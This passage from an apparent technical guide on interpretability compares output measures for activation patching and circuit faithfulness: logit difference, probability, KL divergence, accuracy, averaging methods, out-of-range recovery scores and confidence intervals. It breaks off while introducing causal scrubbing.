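Their main reason is that a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not to a probability. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of that stream. Suppose a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On an IOI prompt, it adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability of the correct name depends on how high that probability already was. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or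 by 40. In the two-answer model, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds 1.6.

They show the effect in GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in the probability, which hardly changes in later layers. Someone who saw only the probabilities might conclude that one layer is responsible for nearly all of the prediction. The argument is a rule of thumb, as they acknowledge, and it fails for components whose output depends on the current logit difference.

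Logit difference also gives researchers control over what they measure. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Patching might well affect this head, but the head plays no part in choosing between Mary and John. It raises the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference, so only logit difference keeps it out of the circuit.

Logit difference ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If a circuit puts "Mary" 3.56 above "John" but "the" far above both, it still scores 100%. The score can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular risk when restoring activations in a corrupted run, since the corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer strongly. A patch that merely damages the model pushes its output towards uniform. In the two-answer model, that moves the logit difference from −4 to 0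 and scores 50%, although the patch has restored nothing. Checking the two log-probabilities separately exposes such cases. A baseline near 0 also helps, because an undecided model then scores 0%.

Logit difference also needs a wrong answer to compare with. If the corrupted prompt is about the Colosseum, "Rome" can serve as the alternative to "Paris", but corruption with Gaussian noise doesn't provide an alternative. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two corruption methods, they used the wrong answer from the token-replacement prompt for both. Researchers who use multiple-choice questions can avoid picking a single wrong option. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options.

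### What probability exaggerates and what it misses

Zhang and Nanda extended their fact-recall experiment with GPT-2 XL from the last subject token to every token position to see how much the output measure matters. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
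|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last token's effect is more than four times that of the middle tokens by one measure and only slightly larger by the other. With noise, the two measures rank the positions differently. Normalizing wouldn't remove these differences, because dividing both positions' effects by the same gap leaves their ratio unchanged.

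The sigmoid plausibly explains why a map of patching effects looks sharper in probability than in logits. In the two-answer model, a patch that reaches a logit difference of +2 has three times the effect of one that reaches −2 when measured in logit difference (75% against 25%), but more than eight times the effect in probability (90% against 10.5%). Measuring in probability makes small effects that start from a confident wrong answer look smaller, and effects that carry the model past the midpoint look larger.

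Probability can also miss a component. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name and so hurt performance on IOI. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers. Zhang and Nanda looked for these heads by replacing the second "John" with "Mary" and then restoring one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

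In the corrupted run, the original correct name had an average probability of 0.03. Since a probability can't go below zero, no head could have an effect below −0.03. The average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so the threshold for a harmful head was −0.027. To reach it, a head had to lower the name's probability from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, had an effect of −0.022, so it went undetected.

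In the same experiment, logit difference, which has no floor, detected both negative heads, as did KL divergence. Probability and logit difference detected equal numbers of the other kinds of heads in the IOI circuit, so probability only missed components that work against the task. How close the probability gets to its floor depends on the corruption. Noise left the correct name with a probability of 0.13, and the probability measure then detected both negative heads. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowered the correct name's probability to 0.0005, and the measure missed both heads.

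Patching in the other direction, by corrupting a single head in a clean run, should be less prone to this because the correct name starts at an average probability of 49% and can rise or fall.

Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the lower bound but keeps the upper one. In the two-answer model, recovery in log-probability is −50%, 47%, 83%, 97% and 100.4% for the five patches. This is almost the same as recovery in KL up to a logit difference of +2, because the clean model gives the correct answer 98% probability and the divergence therefore consists almost entirely of the loss on that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider log-probability a good measure on the whole, but they object that it saturates and that it can't distinguish a component that raises the correct answer's logit from one that lowers the logits of the alternatives.

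### Accuracy is all or nothing

Accuracy is the fraction of prompts the model answers correctly. Each prompt counts as either right or wrong, so −6 and −2 in the table both count as wrong, and +2 and +6 both count as right.

Makelov and colleagues patched a single direction in the activations of one MLP in GPT-2 small, trying to make the model choose the wrong name. The patch removed 46.7% of the logit difference on average but changed the model's choice on only 4.2% of prompts. The logit difference, usually about 3.5, dropped to somewhat under 2, which still favours the right name. They argue that an effect of this size is significant even when accuracy hardly changes, because several components often contribute to the same signal and three components with effects this large would reliably change the answer.

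The threshold can also overstate one component's role. If many components each add a little, the one that happens to carry the model past zero can appear responsible for the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for finding components. They are more favourable to accuracy for testing a finished circuit, where the aim is, in a sense, to find out whether the model answers correctly.

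### Tasks with several right answers

Logit difference is harder to apply when a prompt has more than one correct continuation. For example, after "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the 58 two-digit numbers from 42 to 99 are correct and the other 42 are wrong.

Summing the logits on each side and subtracting works only if both sides have the same number of tokens. With 58 tokens on one side and 42 on the other, adding 1 to every logit raises the difference by 16 without changing any probability. Averaging the logits on each side solves this problem, but Hanna and colleagues find it "not entirely satisfying". One drawback is that an average gives a number the model would almost never output as much weight as the most likely number.

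They use the probability difference instead:

$$\sum_{y=42}^{99} p(y) - \sum_{y=00}^{41} p(y)$$

GPT-2 small scores 0.81 on this measure with clean prompts. With corrupted prompts, where the war starts in 1701, it scores −0.46 because the model often names years that are too early for the original prompt. These two values are the endpoints of the recovery score. Hanna and colleagues use the same measure for subject-verb agreement, where many verbs are acceptable. They use logit difference for tasks with a single right answer, since probability can hide negative components.

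More recent work makes the same division. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use logit difference when the right and wrong answers are single tokens and probability difference otherwise. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses probability difference for numerical comparison and subject-verb agreement, and also reports it for tasks where the paper considers logits misleading. One reason it gives is that a value between −1 and 1 is easier to compare across prompts.

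Probability difference still saturates, and it mixes two abilities. For subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small has a clean value of only 0.16 and a corrupted value of −0.16, presumably because much of the probability goes to words that aren't verbs. Imagine a circuit that makes every verb twice as likely as the full model does, with the same preference between singular and plural. Its probability difference is 0.32, so its recovery score is

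$$\frac{0.32 - (-0.16)}{0.16 - (-0.16)} = 150\%$$

This circuit is no better at agreement. It just expects a verb more often.

The logarithm of the ratio of the two total probabilities would avoid this problem. It depends only on the relative probability of right and wrong answers, doesn't saturate, and equals the ordinary logit difference when there is one right token and one wrong token. For the imaginary circuit it would give exactly 100%.

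### The case for KL divergence and the case against it

KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run, so the researcher doesn't have to pick answer tokens. It therefore applies to every task, including those where nobody can list the right answers. Conmy and colleagues recommended it for this reason, and Zhang and Nanda call it reasonable for finding circuits.

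KL divergence also penalizes circuits that leave out negative components. Suppose a model's helpful heads contribute +6 to the logit difference and its harmful heads contribute −2, for a total of +4. A circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones reaches +6. Its logit difference recovered is 150%, which a careless reader could mistake for success, whereas KL divergence counts the excess as an error.

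But KL doesn't fully solve the problem. A circuit with only two thirds of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones still matches the full model's logit difference of +4, so in a two-answer model it scores 100% on every measure. With a real vocabulary, these omissions are less likely to cancel for every token at once, but KL still compares only outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the treatment of negative components as unsolved.

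Hanna and colleagues obtained mixed results when they used KL to search for circuits. Their method estimates each connection's importance from gradients. On IOI, circuits found with logit difference levelled off at about 0.6 recovery, while circuits built from actual patching effects passed 0.8. Using KL instead removed this shortfall. On a task where the model names the category of an object ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems"), the KL-guided search found a circuit that reached full recovery, which circuits built from actual patching effects never did. They therefore suspect the search left out important heads that lower performance.

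The main objection to KL divergence is that it counts changes unrelated to the task. If a circuit for choosing between two names lowers the probability that the model assigns to any name coming next, its KL-based recovery score drops. Heimersheim and Nanda see this as a drawback of comparing whole outputs.

Plain KL divergence also measures distance without direction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies how adding a vector to a model's activations makes it refuse requests. The paper notes that when only the distance from the corrupted output is measured, a connection can look important even if it moves the output away from both the corrupted and clean distributions. It therefore also tests a directional version, the divergence from the corrupted output minus the divergence from the clean output. The results were close to those with logit difference, which remained the main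 measure.

The algebra makes this agreement unsurprising. Write $P$ for the clean distribution, $P^*$ for the corrupted one, and $Q$ for the patched one, with logits $z_i$. The terms that involve only $P$ and $P^*$ are constant, and the normalizing term of the softmax cancels because both distributions sum to 1. What remains is

$$D(P^* \| Q) - D(P \| Q) = \text{const} + \sum_i (P_i - P^*_i)\, z_i$$

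This is a logit difference over the whole vocabulary, with each token's logit weighted by its clean probability minus its corrupted probability. In the two-answer model it is a constant times $d$, so it has the same recovery score as logit difference.

KL also causes numerical problems. Wu and colleagues got infinite values for the small model Pythia-160M because the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to exactly zero, so they left KL out of their main results. Their experiments with it led to qualitatively similar conclusions. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids those zeros.

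Rounding causes more widespread errors when two distributions are almost equal. The true divergence then shrinks with the square of their difference, but the usual formula computes it by adding much larger terms that nearly cancel. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the standard functions of PyTorch, the software library many researchers use to run these models. For true divergences near $10^{-7}$, 86% of the 32-bit results for simple distributions were off by at least 1%. At still smaller divergences, about three in ten results were negative. In circuit analyses of GPT-2 models, such errors affected between 19% and 59% of the scores for individual connections.

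Setting negative KL divergences to zero, the usual remedy, doesn't correct wrong values that are positive. Higher precision isn't enough either if the log-probabilities were already rounded before the comparison. Yang and colleagues compute the divergence from the logits with a rearranged formula, which nearly eliminates the errors. Scores for whole circuits are less prone to these errors because their divergences are usually much larger. For divergences between 0.1 and 1, only 0.1% of the 32-bit results in the tests were off by 1% or more.

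### When the measures disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda expect the measures to agree when one tests a finished circuit, because the result should be close to yes or no. In the two-answer model, the measures do agree near the top of the scale, where a circuit that reaches a logit difference of +3.8 scores between 97.5% and 100% on all three. During the search for components, most effects are partial, so the scores will differ even if nothing is wrong.

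Much of the disagreement between these measures arises because probability and KL divergence don't change linearly with logit difference. The same output can score 50% in logit difference and 84% in KL. To check for other causes, one can use the measured logit differences to calculate what probability and KL would be if the two answers were the only tokens, then compare the results with the measured values. Any large discrepancy must come from the rest of the vocabulary.

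Suppose that on an IOI prompt the clean model assigns a probability of 0.70 to Mary, 0.02 to John and 0.28 to all other words combined. The corrupted run swaps the two names. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the model assigns 0.35 to Mary, 0.01 to John and 0.64 to all other words, whose probabilities relative to one another are unchanged. The odds of Mary over John are still 35 to 1.

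| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.56 | −3.56 | 3.56 | 100% |
| Probability of Mary | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 49% |
| KL divergence from clean | 0 | 2.42 | 0.27 | 89% |

Saturation can't explain the low probability score, because it would have pushed that score up towards 100%. The circuit chooses between the names as well as the full model does, but it is only half as likely to produce a name. The logit difference score of 100% is the relevant one if the researchers claim only to explain the choice between the names, as Wang and colleagues did. To explain why the model outputs "Mary", they would also need the part of the model that makes a name likely, which the circuit leaves out.

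If the logit difference rises while the log-probability of the correct answer stays flat or falls, the patch may only have lowered the wrong answer's logit. If a patch clearly lowers the logit difference but barely changes the probability of the correct answer, that probability was probably already close to zero in the corrupted run. A large change in logit difference with no change in accuracy suggests that the patched component is one of several that contribute to the answer.

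Accuracy and KL divergence can also rank two circuits differently. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that a small change can flip the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a larger change may not flip it when one answer is well ahead. If the probability of the preferred answer drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If it drops from 0.98 to 0.60, the answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.42, about 500 times as large.

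Comparing measures takes little extra compute because they all use the same runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports KL, the average probability of the correct token, and how often that token is among the model's top one, five and ten predictions. Geng and colleagues computed KL, logit difference and probability difference from the same runs of each circuit. For all three measures, they found pairs of circuits in which the one with the higher score reproduced the model's answers less well.

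## Averaging over prompts, and scores above 100% or below zero

The full model, the baseline and the circuit each have a different output on every prompt, and researchers can combine these values in two ways. They can average the output measures over all prompts and then compute a single score, which is a ratio of means. Or they can compute a score for each prompt and average the scores, which is a mean of ratios. The two agree if the gap is the same on every prompt. If it varies, they can be far apart, as in this invented example with a baseline of 0:

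| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 900% |

The ratio of means is 7.2/7.1, or 101%, while the mean of ratios is 360%. On the third prompt, the circuit is only 0.8 away from the full model, but its score is 900% because the denominator is 0.1.

If $g_i$ is the gap on prompt $i$ and $R_i$ the score on that prompt, the ratio of means is

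$$R_\text{means} = \frac{\sum_i g_i R_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

This is also an average of the per-prompt scores, but one in which each prompt counts in proportion to its gap. The third prompt has a weight of 0.1/7.1, or 1.4%, whereas the mean of ratios gives it a weight of one third. The difference between the two versions is

$$\bar{R} - R_\text{means} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R_i, g_i)}{\bar{g}}$$

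so the mean of ratios is higher when scores tend to be higher on prompts with small gaps.

Papers use both ratios of means and means of ratios, often under the name "faithfulness". Wang and colleagues got their 87% for the IOI circuit from a ratio of means. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also divides means, after subtracting the fully ablated model's value from both. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, pairs each prompt with a random prompt that has a different answer, computes a score for each pair and averages the scores. According to the paper, its normalization typically keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, and a single pair with a small gap can push the score outside that range.

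Miller and colleagues computed the IOI circuit's score both ways and got substantially higher values from the mean of ratios. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. For example, a prompt scores 30,000% if the circuit's logit difference is 3 and the full model's is 0.01. One such prompt among 1,000 adds 30 percentage points to the mean of ratios and hardly changes the ratio of means. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit on 0.7% of IOI prompts, so a large sample is bound to include some prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero.

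Wu and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the ratio of means. First, most methods for finding circuits rank connections by their importance averaged over prompts, so they look for a circuit that reproduces the model's total behaviour over all prompts. The ratio of means measures how much of this total the circuit recovers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that dividing each prompt's importance scores by its gap would suit the mean of ratios better. Second, extreme scores on prompts with small gaps come from the division and don't indicate a serious defect in the circuit, so these prompts should count for less.

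The ratio of means can hide failures on prompts where the full model's logit difference is small. If the full model has logit differences of 8 and 1 and the circuit has 8 and 0, the ratio of means is 89% and the mean of ratios is 50%. The circuit has lost the behaviour completely on the second prompt. When a model's hard cases matter, it is better to score them separately.

The average score depends on the mix of prompts, whichever averaging method is used. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scores consistently higher when the repeated name comes first in the opening clause ("John and Mary ... John") than when it comes second ("Mary and John ... John"). A dataset with more prompts of the first kind would therefore give the same circuit a higher score.

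### Errors that cancel

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 6 on one and 0 on the other. With a baseline of 0, the circuit scores 200% on the first prompt and 0% on the second. The mean of ratios and the ratio of means (3/3) are both 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the full model on either prompt.

One can detect this by taking absolute values before averaging:

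$$E = \frac{\sum_i |m_{\text{full},i} - m_{\text{circuit},i}|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

$E$ is 100% for the circuit with 6 and 0, and 10% for a circuit that reaches 2.7 on both prompts. In the example with three prompts, $E$ is 21%, although the ratio of means is 101%. The ratio is close to 100% there because of cancellation too, as an excess of 0.8 on the third prompt offsets shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.3 on the others. Dividing by the summed gaps keeps prompts with tiny gaps from dominating $E$. Using $|1 - R_\text{means}|$ instead would not prevent cancellation, because it takes the absolute value after the errors have been combined.

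High and low scores seem to cancel out in the IOI circuit's average. Miller and colleagues report that the middle half of its per-prompt scores spans up to 50% (the interquartile range). They conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. They think a good circuit should have low variance across prompts. If it doesn't, the search for the circuit has partly optimized the balance between prompts far above 100% and prompts below 0%. They found similar variation in a circuit that completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case along with the average.

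The risk is greater when researchers search for a circuit whose average score is 100%. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters notice arithmetic errors such as "5 + 8 = 16". They started with the 100 connections with the highest estimated importance, added 20 at a time, and stopped once the mean of ratios was between 99% and 101%. The resulting circuits have 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. But the average can fall in this range because high and low scores balance, so it would help to know how many individual prompts score near 100%. Bertolazzi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, which should remove most negative gaps but not the small positive ones.

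### What puts a score outside the range

A simplified model shows when a score leaves the range from 0 to 100%. Suppose the logit difference is the sum of a contribution $c$ from the circuit and a contribution $o$ from all other components. Ablation changes these to $c'$ and $o'$. The full model then has $c + o$, the circuit with everything else ablated has $c + o'$, and the fully ablated model has $c' + o'$. The recovery score is

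$$R = \frac{c - c'}{(c - c') + (o - o')}$$

If the gap is positive, the score exceeds 100% exactly when $o < o'$ and is negative exactly when $c < c'$. The first condition means that the components outside the circuit support the right answer less in the intact model than after ablation. Real networks aren't additive, because later components react to changes in earlier ones, but the additive model covers the main cases.

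A circuit can score above 100% because it leaves out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Suppose the circuit contributes 4.5 to the logit difference and the omitted components contribute −1.0, so the full model has a logit difference of 3.5. If ablation brings the omitted components' contribution to zero, the circuit's score is 4.5/3.5, or 129%.

A score can also exceed 100% because the replacement values favour the right answer, even if the components outside the circuit don't oppose it. Suppose the circuit contributes 3.0 to the logit difference and the other components contribute 0.5, again for a total of 3.5. If the replacement values for those other components contribute 1.5, the circuit reaches 4.5, and the plain ratio is 129% as before. If the circuit's own components contribute nothing when ablated, the fully ablated model has a logit difference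 of 1.5. With this as the baseline, the score is 3.0/2.0, or 150%.

Replacement values can also make the score negative. If they contribute −3.5, the same circuit's logit difference drops to −0.5 and its plain ratio to −14%. With an explicit baseline of −3.5, the score is 3.0/7.0, or 43%, which is within the 0–100% range.

Miller and colleagues observed such a push in a Pythia-2.8B circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With the whole model mean-ablated, accuracy was about one third, as expected from guessing. When they instead replaced activations with those from prompts about athletes in other sports, accuracy fell to 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit, because the replacement activations always favoured a wrong sport.

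*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which uses further training to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, reports recovery scores from 0.53 to 1.25, with a median of 0.95, across more than 30 combinations of model and task. It interprets scores above 1 as cases where replacing activations with those from another prompt strengthens the model's preference for the right answer. This could happen because the ablation removes activations that worked against the right answer or because the replacement activations favour it, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

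The plain ratio is negative when the full model prefers the right answer and the circuit prefers the wrong one. If the circuit has a logit difference of −0.7 and the full model has 3.5, the ratio is −20%. Wu and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model gives verbs of the correct number 0.120 more probability than verbs of the wrong number. A circuit found on that prompt alone reaches 0.072. A circuit of similar size, found on a prompt with a different sentence structure, gives −0.224, so it favours the wrong verbs. Only 12.6% of the connections in either circuit are in both.

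With an explicit baseline, a negative score doesn't always mean that the circuit gives the wrong answer. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the baseline has 1.0 and the circuit has 0.5. The circuit still ranks the right answer higher, but its score is −0.5/2.5, or −20%. A circuit can also give the wrong answer and have a positive score. With the same full model and a baseline of −3.5, a circuit at −0.7 scores 40%.

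A tiny gap makes the score unstable. An error of 0.2 in the circuit's logit difference changes the score by 5 percentage points if the gap is 4, and by 200 if it is 0.1. This can affect a whole dataset as well as single prompts. *Beyond Patching* compares methods for ranking attention heads by corrupting more and more of the top-ranked heads. Its score is inverted, so it should fall from 1 when no heads are corrupted to 0 when all of them are. But on two tasks about larger numbers in Pythia-160M, every method gave some values above 1.5 or below −0.5. Random rankings were just as unstable, and the problem didn't occur on the year version of the task in GPT-2 small. The paper therefore attributes the instability to a small gap in Pythia-160M rather than to the methods, and presents these results only for completeness.

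If the full model does worse than the baseline, the gap between them, which is the score's denominator, is negative and the score has the wrong sign. For example, with a baseline of 0 and a full model at −0.5, which means it prefers the wrong answer, a circuit that corrects this and reaches 1.0 scores −200%, while a circuit that is even more wrong, at −1.0, scores +200%. Wu and colleagues found that negative gaps on individual prompts were very rare, but a single prompt can strongly affect a mean of ratios if its gap is negative and close to zero.

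### Telling the causes apart

The three raw values rule out most of the candidates.

| Full model | Baseline | Circuit | Score | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 129% | missing opposition | do the omitted components lower the logit difference in the clean run? |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 150% | helpful replacement values | does the excess disappear with other replacement values? |
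| 3.5 | 0 | −0.7 | −20% | preference for the wrong answer | on which prompts does the sign change? |
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −20% | circuit below a high baseline | what does the baseline still contain? |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 900% | tiny gap | how large is the raw difference? |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | −200% | negative gap | can the model do the task on these prompts? |

It makes sense to check the gap first. If it is negative, or small compared with its variation across prompts, the score provides little information about the circuit, and it's better to report the raw values. With a mean of ratios, one should also check the gaps of individual prompts, since a few can be near zero even when the average gap is large. Plotting each prompt's score against its gap helps, because extreme scores caused by the division will cluster where the gap is close to zero.

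If the gap is large and the score is above 100%, the excess may come from leaving out components that oppose the answer, from the replacement values, or from both. Each omitted component's output to the residual stream shows how much it adds directly to the logit difference in the clean run. Strongly negative contributions suggest that the circuit is missing opposing components, though a component can also oppose the answer indirectly, through its effect on later components. An excess that appears under resampling and disappears under mean ablation suggests that the replacement values are responsible. If the suspected opposing components explain the excess, adding them back to the circuit should lower the score towards 100%.

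### Clipping

Setting scores above 100% to 100% and negative scores to 0% removes information needed to diagnose them. A circuit without its opposing heads (129%), a prompt with a tiny gap (900%), and a circuit found with Edge Pruning, a method that removes connections by training (148.6%), would all be reported as 100%.

Clipping each prompt's score before averaging causes a different problem, because it counts every score above 100% as a perfect match. A circuit that scores 60% on half the prompts and 140% on the other half has a mean of ratios of 100%, and clipping lowers it to 80%. In the example with three prompts, clipping lowers the mean from 360% to 93%, even though the circuit's logit difference on the third prompt is nine times the full model's.

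Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu treat values above 100% as overshoot and don't clip them. In one of their results, the 3,000 highest-ranked connections recover 103.0% of the value along a sycophancy direction. Mueller and colleagues leave the scores in their benchmark unbounded because it's hard to know in advance how high or low a realistic network can score, so any bound would lose information.

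### Is 130% better than 100%?

If the aim is to explain what the model does, a circuit that scores 130% is as far off as one that scores 70%. With a full-model logit difference of 3.5 and a baseline of 0, the two circuits have logit differences of 4.55 and 2.45. The odds for the right answer are 33 to 1 in the full model, and 95 to 1 and 12 to 1 in the circuits. Wu and colleagues therefore use "unfaithfulness", $|1 - R|$, which is 0.3 for both circuits and 0 for one that scores 100%.

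A circuit that overshoots is also less useful for explaining mistakes. Suppose that on a difficult prompt the helpful components contribute 1.0 to the logit difference and the opposing ones contribute −1.2, so the model gets the answer wrong. A circuit with only the helpful components gets it right, so it can't show why the model fails.

Other researchers want to find the components that improve performance on a task, and for them a score above 100% is welcome. Mueller and colleagues point out that the literature uses faithfulness both for this aim and for finding every component with a measurable effect, good or bad. They consider both aims valid, and their benchmark has a separate score for each. But many studies mix the two, for instance by searching for components with any strong effect and then treating a higher score as better.

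Leaving out the negative name movers may help someone who wants to strengthen a behaviour or cut a model down to the parts that do a task well. For that purpose, a circuit that scores 129% may be an improvement, but the score alone doesn't establish this. A tiny gap can produce 900% with a logit difference of only 0.9, and a negative gap can produce 200% for a circuit that is worse than the full model. Even with a sizeable positive gap, a score of 129% may come from prompts the model already answered correctly, in which case accuracy doesn't improve. The natural way to show better performance is to compare the raw performance of the circuit and the full model on the same prompts.

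### Why one prompt's score rises and falls as the circuit grows

On single prompts, a circuit's score often doesn't approach 100% steadily as researchers add connections. Wu and colleagues describe a subject-verb agreement prompt on which a circuit in GPT-2 small with 31 connections has an unfaithfulness of 0.267, which corresponds to a score of 73% or 127%. With more connections, the unfaithfulness rises to around 80, so the score is about 8,000 percentage points away from 100%.

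This can happen when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.1, the baseline is 0, and four connections contribute 2.0, −1.9, 1.0 and −1.0. Adding them in this order gives the following scores:

| Connections in the circuit | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2,000% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1,100% |
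| 4 | 0.1 | 100% |

The circuit with two connections scores 100% by coincidence. Wu and colleagues explain that a circuit is a function over all possible inputs, so a poor circuit can match the full model on one input while differing from it on others. Adding connections can then bring the circuit closer to the model overall but further from it on that one input. Averaging over many prompts makes such coincidences less likely, and the population scores in their experiments did improve more steadily with circuit size.

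For single prompts they propose a "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, the worst value among the tested circuits of the same size or larger. In the table, the circuit with two connections has an unfaithfulness of 0 but a pessimistic unfaithfulness of 10, because a larger circuit scores 1,100%. This measure never rises as the circuit grows, but it also depends on which larger circuits the search tested.

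Wu and colleagues tested whether scores vary between prompts because a circuit chosen for its average importance suits some prompts better than others. They searched for a separate circuit on each prompt, at a fixed size of about 826 connections, and unfaithfulness still varied greatly. Among prompts with the same sentence structure, most had low values, but the worst reached 20. High pessimistic values tended to occur on prompts where the gap was near zero, yet the raw difference between the circuit and the full model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The extreme scores therefore came from dividing by a small gap, not from unusually large errors.

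Wu and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call "selective contribution scaling", for why the raw difference doesn't shrink in proportion to the gap. They find that prompts with larger gaps get most of the extra signal from the most important connections, while the many weak ones contribute about as much as they do on prompts with smaller gaps. For example, suppose the connections outside the circuit contribute −0.2 on each of two prompts, and those inside contribute 4.2 on one and 0.3 on the other. The gaps are then 4.0 and 0.1, so the circuit scores 105% and 300%, although the raw error is 0.2 on both. The correlations behind this explanation held up well across three tasks and two small models, with some exceptions on the task of naming a later year.

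Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. This is convincing for the extreme scores but less so for the wide interquartile range that Miller and colleagues found. GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI averages 3.56, so tiny gaps are unlikely to account for the spread in the middle half of the prompts. Raw differences can show whether a particular score is harmless. A score of 300% is harmless if the circuit differs from the model by only 0.1, but if a prompt scores 200% and the difference is 3, the circuit is missing something or adding something on that prompt.

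### Putting an interval on the score

A recovery score is a ratio of two averages, and both vary with the sample of prompts. The bootstrap is the simplest way to get a 95% confidence interval for the score. It draws $n$ prompts at random, with replacement, from the $n$ in the test, recomputes the score from their raw values, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Each prompt's full-model, baseline and circuit values must stay together in each draw, because they tend to rise and fall together, and resampling them separately would usually make the interval too wide.

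Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report that restoring the refusal direction recovered 94.2% of the lost log-odds on 64 prompts, with a 95% interval of 90.7% to 97.6%. They treat questions, not generated responses, as the independent observations because responses to the same question resemble one another.

For a ratio of means there is also an approximate formula. With $a_i$ for the circuit's value minus the baseline on prompt $i$, and $g_i$ for the gap, the standard error is

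$$\operatorname{SE}(R) \approx \frac{1}{|\bar{g}|} \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (a_i - R\,g_i)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

and the 95% interval is roughly $R \pm 2\operatorname{SE}(R)$. The average gap is in the denominator, so a small gap widens the interval. If the average gap is so uncertain that it could be zero, neither this formula nor the bootstrap gives a trustworthy interval, and the difference between the circuit and the full model in raw units is a better thing to report.

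The interval describes the uncertainty of the average score, so it can be narrow even if the circuit fails on most prompts. Suppose the full model always has a logit difference of 3, while the circuit reaches 6 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 10 percentage points and the interval runs from 80% to 120%. With 10,000 prompts, it runs from 98% to 102%, although the circuit still doesn't match the model on any prompt. The quartiles of the per-prompt scores, or the absolute error $E$, describe the variation between prompts.

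The interval should also be computed on prompts that weren't used to choose the circuit. Bertolazzi and colleagues ranked connections on 5,000 prompt pairs per template and used another 1,000 to decide how many to keep. Their search ended when the score on those 1,000 pairs was between 99% and 101%, so that score isn't an independent test of the circuit.

Resampling prompts for a fixed circuit misses the variation that comes from the search, which can find a different circuit when repeated. *Circuit Condensation* repeated 23 of its runs with the same settings and random seed. Most produced a circuit of the same size, but one IOI circuit had 18 connections in the original run and 67 in the repeat, at the same accuracy. Including this variation requires repeating the search on resampled prompts and scoring each new circuit on held-out prompts.

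## Loss recovered: scoring explanations and sparse autoencoders

Researchers use prediction loss when they want to account for all of a model's performance on a body of text, not just its choice between two answers. They report a score called "loss recovered" when they test explanations of what a model's components compute and when they test sparse autoencoders. The formula is the same in both cases, but the baselines differ, and either baseline can be far worse than a guess that ignores the input.

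### Causal scrubbing

The circuit tests described so far check which components a task needs. *Causal scrubbing* also tests claims about what those components compute. For example, a hypothesis about a model that reads three numbers might be that component A detects whether the first number is above 3, component B detects whether the second is, and component D detects whether at least one of those two numbers is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C don't matter.

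If this is right, many activations are interchangeable. A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should work just as well as its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation could come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once:

1. Draw a reference input and keep its correct answer.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component with a claimed feature, draw a new input that has the same value of that feature, and compute the component's activation from that input. Treat the components that feed into it in the same way.
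3. Wherever the hypothesis treats something as irrelevant, use the activation from a random input.
4. Measure the loss of the resulting output against the reference answer, and average over many repetitions.

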